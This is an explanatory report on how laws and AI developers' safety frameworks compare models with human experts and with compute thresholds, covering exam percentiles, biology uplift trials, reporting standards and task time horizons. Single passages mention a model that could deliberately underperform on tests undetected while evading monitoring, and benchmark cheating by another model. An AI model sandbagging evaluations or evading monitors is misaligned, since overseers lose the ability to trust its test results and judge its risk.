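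Legislators and officials needed a clear way to decide which AI models their rules covered, and in 2023 and 2024 they mostly used training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

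Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The UK government had defined frontier AI in much the same way for its summit. Neither definition compares models with people, so a model could qualify even if it did worse than people at most things.

As a legal threshold, compute has practical advantages over a human percentile, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and doesn't need a reference group. If a law had covered every model above the 85th percentile on the bar exam, it would have covered GPT-4 under the February Illinois chart but not under the July one. A company could have argued for whichever chart suited it, or trained its model to do slightly worse on the exam.

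But compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it gets worse over time. The UK summit paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the compute needed for the same performance each year. If that rate held, a model trained in October 2026 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations would match one trained with 10^26 in October 2023, yet fall far below the executive order's threshold. Improvements after the main training run have a similar effect. The 2025 international report cites a review of 16 such methods, which generally used less than 1% of the original training compute and improved models about as much as five times the training compute would have.

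Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk on grounds that include its benchmark results, level of autonomy and number of users. None of the grounds is based on how the model ranks against people.

Some definitions, including those in newer American laws and bills, compare AI with people, but these comparisons describe a danger and don't determine which models the rules cover.

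| Rule or bill | Training compute | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | more than 10^26 | helping non-experts make weapons |
| EU AI Act (2024) | more than 10^25 | none in its test for systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | more than 10^26 | giving "expert-level assistance" with weapons |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill, 2025) | more than 10^26 | matching or exceeding human cognitive performance in most domains |

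California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law counts "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as one source of such risk. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft. Here the comparison with people concerns conduct rather than ability, so test scores are not relevant.

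The federal bill, introduced the same month by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a government programme to test advanced models. Whether a model must take part would depend on its compute. The bill compares AI with human cognitive performance in its definition of artificial superintelligence, one of the dangers the programme would look for. The White House economists noted in January 2026 that people also disagree about the definition of artificial general intelligence, with some definitions requiring AI to match people at all intellectual tasks and others at only many of them.

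Like "the median human" in the UK paper, these phrases leave unclear which people the model is being compared with. The bill doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult or the best specialist in each field, and a model could reach the first level years before the second. "Expert-level" in SB 53 is narrower, but it could refer to a professor of virology or an experienced laboratory technician, and a weapon-maker might need different help from each. To test for expert-level assistance, a developer or regulator would first have to choose the experts, the task and how much help counts.

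## Why do safety decisions rest on comparisons with experts?

Lawmakers put "expert-level assistance" into California's SB 53 without specifying which experts they meant or how much help counts. AI developers face the same questions in their safety policies, where they promise to add safeguards to a model, or to withhold it, if it could seriously help someone planning mass harm. Measuring that help takes weeks of work with volunteers, so developers also compare the model's answers with experts' answers, which is much quicker.

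Comparisons with experts mostly serve as an early warning. In the safety reports of 2025 and 2026, developers usually justified new safeguards with other evidence. One human percentile, for persuasion, did feed directly into an OpenAI risk rating, but the company dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025.

### Help for novices, scores for experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI won't release a model at this level without strong safeguards. Anthropic has a similar threshold for help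 to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and neither threshold mentions outscoring experts.

Safety decisions use expert scores because dangerous biological work has required scarce expertise, including advice on what to do when an experiment fails. A novice would get further if they could phone an expert at any time, and a model whose advice is as good as the expert's would give them nearly the same help. But the novice may not know what to ask or which answers to believe, and good advice can't replace hands-on skill.

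The reasoning is more reliable in the other direction. A model that does much worse than experts on questions about failed experiments is unlikely to be a good substitute for one. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company wrote that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. Even a low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. When OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out in September, the company disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

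At higher levels of danger, some thresholds compare the model with experts directly, and that comparison is itself what the developer needs to know. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team with the model could do novel weapons work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for AI research if its effect equals giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

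### Who were the experts?

Four sets of expert baselines come up repeatedly. OpenAI based its "PhD-level" claim for o1 on GPQA, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the test's human scores. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers models released up to October 2025 and includes baselines for the institute's private question sets. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) includes baselines from scientists the company tested itself.

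| Test | Questions | Experts | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 448, multiple choice, in biology, physics and chemistry | people holding or pursuing a PhD in the field | 65% (74% without questions they later judged flawed) |
| VCT | 279 in one 2026 version, most with images | virologists, each in their own speciality | 22.1% |
| UK biology set | over 280, open-ended | PhD holders or equivalent professionals | 38% |
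| UK chemistry set | over 280, open-ended | PhD holders or equivalent professionals | 48% |
| OpenAI's laboratory protocol test | 108, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory experience | median 42%, consensus 57% |

GPQA uses questions designed so that a web search wouldn't be enough to answer them. Skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, which were chosen because both expert checkers had answered them correctly and most non-experts hadn't. The checkers' score on this subset is therefore 100% by construction and doesn't show what a new expert would get. OpenAI avoided this problem for o1 by recruiting its own experts. GPQA also isn't a test of dangerous knowledge, and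 OpenAI mentioned GPQA's biology questions in o1's safety report only as background, without a score.

The VCT is closer to dangerous work, although it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues.

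Much of the reason experts score only 22% is that a question earns credit only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has seven statements and an expert has an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly, the expert gets all seven right 0.8^7 = 21% of the time. Someone who is right about 90% of the statements gets full credit on 48% of questions. *Section 2*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, lists VCT scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Mythos Preview. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6 would make about half as many mistakes as the experts on individual statements, which is a large advantage but smaller than "more than twice the expert score" suggests.

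The best-known VCT result is that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists. Zhang and colleagues attribute this 2025 finding to Götting and colleagues, who created the test. The virologists are a much stronger reference group than February's bar candidates, and because they answered questions in their own specialities, unfamiliar topics can't explain their scores. Expert panels are usually small, though. If a model beat 33 people on a panel of 35, it would outscore 94% of them, but adding one virologist who outscored the model would lower that to 92%. STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, calls for details of the human baseline for this kind of reason.

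The UK AI Security Institute counted some people without doctorates as experts, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Models first beat its expert baseline in biology at the start of 2024, and by 2025 the best score was 60% higher than the experts' (about 61% against 38%). In its summary, the Institute also described models as "up to 90% better" than experts at giving advice on failed experiments. The 90% is the relative difference between a little over 80% for models and 44% for experts. Other language models marked the answers.

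OpenAI's baselines depend on how the company combined the experts' scores. On a multiple-choice test of practical know-how, the o1 models beat the median expert's score of 57% but not the consensus score of 80%, which presumably came from pooling the experts' answers. On the laboratory protocol test, they did worse than even the median expert. Results published in the same month showed o1 doing both better and worse than a typical PhD scientist at closely related tasks.

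### A percentile for persuasion

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. To measure persuasion, the company used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. Users post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

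OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models reply to the same posts, and asked evaluators to rate each reply from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations. A model's percentile was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from it got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini all scored in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile.

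OpenAI called this a percentile "of humans", but it ranks individual replies, so someone who had written ten of the human replies would count ten times. The evaluators also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed the mind of the person who wrote the post. Many pairs must tie on a five-point scale, and OpenAI's definition counts only wins, so its figure is conservative on this point.

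OpenAI rated o1 "Medium" for persuasion. It said that o1's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing but that o1 did not outperform top human writers. The first description understates o1's performance, since o1 beat at least 80% of human replies. OpenAI would have regarded a result above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. The rating also drew on other tests, including one in which people compared short political messages and a version of o1 without safeguards won 47.1% of the time against GPT-4o.

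At the time, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place (OpenAI, 2024). Because o1 was rated Medium, OpenAI trained it to refuse more political persuasion tasks. The next month, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported the same percentile range and rating for o3-mini, and OpenAI added live monitoring for influence operations. These safeguards follow more directly from a human percentile than any others in these reports.

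In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no operational part in the work. This seems to contradict its introduction of refusals and monitoring for Medium risks a few months earlier.

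Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader regulatory issue or as part of its usage rules. OpenAI has since returned to the topic under another name, listing "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks in the framework it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. But it calls its approach exploratory, prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, and sets no risk levels, so a model's percentile among Reddit replies no longer triggers any action.

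### Which safeguards cite the expert scores?

OpenAI had 46 experts compare o1's answers to long questions about biological threats with answers that other experts had written with internet access. To make the comparison harder, the company used only the best human answers. The evaluators judged o1's answer more accurate 75% of the time. OpenAI nevertheless rated the biological risk Medium, not High, because it concluded that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat but couldn't enable non-experts, who lacked the necessary hands-on skills.

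In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a set of trials in which the model gave novices notable help. The trials measured this help rather than ranking the model against people.

Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 relies more on comparisons with experts, because the threshold concerned replacing them. The VCT was one of three automated tests for known threats. For novel threats, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On a similar sequence design test, the earlier Mythos Preview had scored above the 75th percentile of such people on average, according to *Section 2*.

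Anthropic considered a result from a defensive exercise its strongest signal. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All six pairs used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored every specialist pair on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

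Anthropic took this to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are too few to establish that. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The ranking therefore fits Anthropic's reading, but it also fits a modest remaining advantage for specialists. No pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how big the advantage was originally.

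Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It therefore released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with new filters that block advanced biology research and pass such requests to an older model. This decision cited a comparison with experts, but the experts were doing two days of realistic work rather than answering test questions.

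In cybersecurity, a model's rank seems to matter less. OpenAI said it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" because the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reports still include expert scores for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 VCT questions that need no images, and warns that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

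### Does a model that beats experts help a novice?

Researchers have tested this directly, and the answer depends on whether the novice is working at a desk or in a laboratory.

Models help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of these tasks, with either several leading models of 2025 or the internet alone. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert baselines. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each alternating between the two conditions, so the results depend heavily on those ten. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, much as in the Oxford trial with patients.

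The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. Because odds differ from probabilities, a 10% success rate in the internet group would correspond to 34% in the group with models, not 47%.

In the laboratory, the help was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to have the internet only. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on biology tests. Over eight weeks, the participants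 worked alone, with no instructor or protocol, on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (p = 0.059). People with models did get further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models found the models less helpful as the eight weeks went on.

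This trial is strong evidence that a model's high score on a biology test doesn't mean it can make a beginner competent in the laboratory within two months. It is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished that the models could have more than doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own studies, novices with a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding doesn't show that the model was the cause, because more motivated participants might both use it more and do better anyway.

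Expert comparisons also can't show which model needs stronger protection when every model beats the experts. By the time of its report, the Institute had found that every leading model it tested beat human experts at advising on failed experiments. Developers who want to know which model needs stronger protection have to measure how much each one helps the people using it.

### The cost of being wrong

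The argument for acting on expert scores anyway is that adding unnecessary safeguards would do much less harm than leaving out necessary ones. For example, if a model that beats experts has only a 5% chance of enabling a novice to cause a disaster, and the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, then safeguards that work have an expected benefit of 50 times their cost. OpenAI follows similar logic when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

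Anthropic admitted that it had favoured broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's filters to release the model sooner. Those filters probably explain much of why Fable 5 did so much worse on GPQA when refusals counted as failures. False alarms hurt scientists with harmless questions most, so Anthropic is also setting up access for vetted users.

An overstated rank makes developers too cautious and users not cautious enough. A developer who overestimates a model's skill in virology adds unnecessary filters. A lawyer who overestimates its legal skill checks its citations less carefully, and a patient who overestimates its medical skill may not see a doctor. The claim that o3 is "better than 94% of virologists" could lead a developer to restrict the model and a laboratory to trust its advice without checking it.

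For safety, the dangerous error is ranking a model too low. This can happen when testers fail to get the best out of the model, or when the expert baseline is too strong. If OpenAI had waited for a model to beat its experts' consensus score of 80% on practical know-how, it would have dismissed the o1 models, which had already outscored the median expert. A novice looking for help would be unlikely to have access to even a median expert.

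## What should a comparison with humans report?

To let readers check it, a comparison between a model and people should report who the people were, how many took part, how the testers recruited them, and what incentive they had to try hard. It should also report whether they had the same questions, time and tools as the model, and how much chance could have moved either score. Researchers have been turning these requirements into checklists, and most audited comparisons don't meet them.

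### What testers leave out

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the papers that introduced 101 tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of people behind it, so at most 21 papers reported how many people took the test. Only one gave their time limit. Kang and colleagues add that the missing details don't show that the studies were careless, only that nobody can now recover how the people were tested.

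In 2025 the Harvard researcher Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines across AI testing. Romero and colleagues, including Wei, list the recurring faults as samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for a good benchmark. Two of the criteria are that a benchmark's makers provide a human performance level and the score expected from guessing. The guessing score would have helped readers of OpenAI's GPT-4 results, where the model did no better than guessing on a school mathematics contest.

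McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before writing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a much more detailed set of rules for the safety reports that developers publish with new models. STREAM has 28 items, and a report earns full credit, half credit or none on each. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though most of the items would suit any exam. A developer has to print the details in the report itself, even if another team ran the human baseline and described it elsewhere. The rules concern only disclosure, so a report can earn full credit for a poor test.

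### What each item would have caught

STREAM requires a developer that uses a human baseline to give the number of people and their qualifications. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited them and disclose any likely bias. McCaslin and colleagues ask for these details because "expert" can mean many things, and the same is true of "test takers". Had OpenAI been required to describe the people behind its bar exam percentile, it would have written something like "people who sat the Illinois exam in February". A lawyer reading that would probably have asked how the model compared with July test takers, who generally score higher.

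The number of people tested matters because a model's rank against a small panel can be far from its rank in the whole field. If a model is exactly as good as the median specialist, its expected share of people outscored is 50%, but on a panel of 12 the share could easily fall anywhere from about 22% to 78%. With 57 people the range is about 37% to 63%, and it takes nearly 400 people to narrow it to five points either side of 50%. When programs were said to have surpassed humans at labelling photographs in 2015, the human baseline came from one person.

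Models' scores also vary from run to run. In 14 of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, the makers neither tested the same model repeatedly nor reported any uncertainty. STREAM therefore requires a range for both the model's score and the human score.

People and models should also answer the same questions in the same format. The SuperGLUE comparisons did not do this, because people usually answered only a sample of the questions. Format can matter as much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, where the model picks a single correct answer. In the harder version, which the test's makers recommend, the model must pick every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

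The virologists' average of 22% comes from the harder version of the test, so comparing it with o3's 59% makes o3 look 2.7 times as accurate as the experts. On the same version, o3 was about twice as accurate. Reed and colleagues had a similar problem when they added human scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The only virology baseline available was for the harder version, which they noted in the caption.

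Kang and colleagues measured how much test conditions affect human accuracy. They had 153 people answer questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. Their accuracy ranged from 66.9% after an 80-millisecond view to 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower score and only 6 beat the higher one.

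No benchmark is likely to give people only 80 milliseconds, so these figures overstate the usual error. But even among people with unlimited time, those who read the question first scored 5.2 percentage points higher. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is nearly 99%, while Kang and colleagues' best group scored 60.6% on a sample of the questions. Their participants saw each image at a fixed size and may have been unable to make out the details. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, and either allowing people to zoom or stating that the display limited their score. Under such a rule, newspapers reporting in 2018 that programs had beaten people at reading would have had to mention that those people were working in a hurry.

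McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting what incentive participants had to do well, since people who make little effort set a low baseline, which makes a model look more capable, or more dangerous, than it is. In their sample wording, specialists earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Some participants in the SuperGLUE human baselines earned $3.60 an hour. Bar exam candidates have a strong motive to pass but little motive to score higher, and a developer that ranks a model far above the pass mark should mention this.

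Under STREAM, a developer also has to state which scores would count as strong evidence and whether it decided this before running the test. For an exam percentile, that would mean naming the reference group in advance. The two Illinois charts differ by 21 percentile points at GPT-4's score, and someone who chooses between them after the test can see which gives the higher percentile. There is no evidence that anyone chose the February chart for that reason, but committing to a chart beforehand would have removed the doubt.

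### OpenAI's bar exam sentence, rewritten

OpenAI's claim was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". A headline that followed the rules might read:

> GPT-4 passes a mock bar exam with 298, beating about 62% of first-time takers and 45% of those who passed, with weaker, unofficially marked essays and no client work tested

At thirty words, this is too long for most newspapers. It omits the essay rank and, apart from the word "about", doesn't warn that the percentiles are estimates. But an editor can cut it after "exam", "298" or "takers" and still print something true. Cutting OpenAI's sentence after "top 10%" would leave readers to guess the reference group, and many would guess wrong.

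A launch page has room for a paragraph:

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. By one estimate, that beats 62% of first-time test takers and 45% of those who pass on their first attempt. Its multiple-choice score beats 79% of first-time test takers, and its written score beats 42%. Two of the researchers marked the written answers without the official guidelines, so the written score is less certain. The exam does not test client interviewing or legal research.

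From that paragraph, a law firm that wants help with drafting can see that the model did worse on the relevant half of the exam. The paragraph still gives single figures where ranges would be more honest. Readers in a hurry will stop after the first sentence, but that does little harm because the first sentence reports only a pass.

A technical report could print a table:

| Item | What OpenAI would report |
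|---|---|
| Score | 298 of 400: 158 on multiple choice, 140 on the written half |
| Pass mark | 270 in most states that use the exam, 273 in the strictest |
| Estimated rank among first-timers | 62nd percentile (multiple choice 79th, written 42nd) |
| Estimated rank among first-timers who passed | 45th percentile (multiple choice 69th, written 15th to 20th) |
| Effect of the prompt's wording | 53rd to 68th percentile among first-timers |
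| Marking | answer key for multiple choice; for the written half, two of the study's authors, who had no official guidelines and knew that a model had written the answers |
| Help that candidates don't get | essay questions split into parts and lightly reworded |
| Not tested | interviewing clients, legal research, the current law of a particular state |

A critic could use the table to redo the comparison with another group. But hardly anyone will quote all of it. A journalist would pick one row, and a press officer could steer them towards the 79th percentile.

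OpenAI couldn't have reported these exact percentiles in March 2023, because Martínez estimated them later. It could have used the Illinois chart for July 2018, which was already public, and reported that GPT-4 scored higher than about 68% of that summer's candidates.

### Do the reports of 2026 comply?

Reed and colleagues scored three safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, giving partial credit, and the scores were low. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of the 20 items that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 on another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 on any test and compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM. The developers could not have followed it, because it appeared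 after their reports.

Two reports from September 2026 contain both good and poor practice. The best example is a test of biological design in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The model receives laboratory measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the results for others, and designs new sequences that should score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave the task to the 57 specialists whom Anthropic had also compared with Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that the specialists were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, that the models had a two-hour budget for running tools, and that Dyno marked both by the same rubric.

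Anthropic also ran a version in which the models had 24 hours and could read reports of earlier attempts, and warned that those results aren't comparable with the human scores. Google DeepMind's 2024 "silver medal" at the mathematics olympiad needed the same warning, since its systems had far more time than the students. Anthropic's comparison still has gaps, because it lists the models' tools but not the participants'. Dyno has tested people since 2018, so some participants probably used older software than the models did.

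Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic compares scores on virology questions with the average score of "expert baseliners", 22.1%. It doesn't say who they were, how many took part or how long they had, and it refers readers to its earlier reports for details of the test. Under STREAM, the report gets credit for giving the experts' score but none for describing the experts, because that information has to be in the document that makes the comparison.

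OpenAI built a test of 156 questions about failed laboratory experiments for its report on GPT-6 Astra. It set a warning threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 independent experts with PhDs.

| | Anthropic, RNA design | Anthropic, virology | OpenAI, failed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 57 | not given | 12 |
| Time allowed | two to three hours | not given | not given |
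| Reward for doing well | not described | not given | not given |
| Human score used as a yardstick | 75th percentile, then the best person | average | 80th percentile |

On a panel of 12, the 80th percentile lies between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so OpenAI's threshold depends on how two people did. This probably made no difference for Astra, because it scored 48.4%, and 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused. A model that scored 38% would have been much harder to judge.

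OpenAI also has newer tests with no human scores, such as predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein. It set preliminary thresholds for these tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing a threshold was difficult. Under STREAM, a developer may use expert opinion in place of a baseline if it explains the method. OpenAI gave the number of experts but not their fields or how it used their answers to set the thresholds.

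Marketing material describes human comparisons less carefully than safety reports do. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes a statement that the model had in effect reached human level on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, by beating a baseline for how efficiently people act. Readers can't tell from the statement who those people were or how many took part, and far more people read launch pages than safety reports.

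### Cost, scarce experts, unread caveats and old baselines

The panel in McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording, 15 specialists working for eight hours at $200 an hour, would cost $24,000 before bonuses. A company that trains leading models can easily afford that, but many university groups can't. Estimating a rank to within five percentile points takes nearly 400 people, or about $640,000 for the same hours and pay. A precise percentile among specialists is therefore seldom worth the cost, and a developer would do better to report the panel's average with its range.

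The objection is much weaker for exams, because thousands of people have already taken them at their own expense. OpenAI could have named the February sitting at no cost.

Some experts are hard to recruit at any price, because a field may have only a few dozen and the law can rule out some of them. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' samples, US export controls restrict a panel mostly to Americans and add 6 to 12 months for approval. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out the human baseline if it explains why and offers another reference point. For example, a small developer can show that its model scores below a stronger one already in use. They warn that repeated comparisons of this kind can make each new model look acceptable beside the last while the models become more dangerous.

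Long caveats also go unread. Headlines about GPT-4 dropped even the short caveat that OpenAI had printed just before the bar exam result. This is a good reason to put the reference group next to the number, where it is harder to drop, and the other details in a full table for people who check claims. Martínez had to begin his re-analysis from a footnote that didn't name its chart. A full table would have saved him that work, and might have let the correction come out while newspapers were still interested. Nobody has tested whether ordinary readers would take in the shorter wording.

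The hardest objection to answer is that human baselines go out of date. Romero and colleagues point out that a baseline loses most of its use when testers replace a benchmark that models have mastered with a harder one. OpenAI thinks models may be close to mastering its test of failed experiments and is considering retiring it. Baselines also go out of date as people's working habits change. The virologists who averaged 22% could not use language models, and as more scientists do use them, that score describes fewer of the experts a model might replace.

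Testers can keep a human baseline useful for longer by dating it and publishing each person's answers, as Kang and colleagues plan to do, so that others can recalculate the comparison for a subset of questions or people. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human score is of little use to readers once models are far ahead of every expert on a test. The developer can then say so and leave the comparison out.

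## Do other measures describe capability better?

Other measures describe capability better for most decisions, because they are based on finished work or repeated attempts, while an exam rank describes one sitting against one group of candidates. But they share the bar exam's main problem, because somebody still has to choose the people, the tasks and the success rate. For one model in 2026, such a choice changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

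### How long a task can a model finish?

White House economists turned from exam scores to task length in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length with a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR researchers Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

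METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are calculated. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

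The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* / *t*)^*s*, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls. If an agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, making the task five times shorter raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so *s* is about 0.86. The same agent would succeed about 23% of the time on eight-hour tasks, and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 35 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

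METR's task times are based on the work of software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals with about five years' experience on average. They start each task with no prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often be faster.

A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

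### The latest horizons

| Model | 50% time horizon | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | plausible range 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | depends on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week | press report, from a suite with longer tasks |

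Unlike a rank, the measure lets forecasters make predictions that can turn out wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, Cotra thought this estimate was much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. If a work week is 40 hours, that figure is at the top of Cotra's January range.

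Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the period measured. METR (2026) found in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, the seven-month figure that White House economists used. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, and Faisal reports 3.6 months. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 10 respectively.

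### Why long horizons are uncertain

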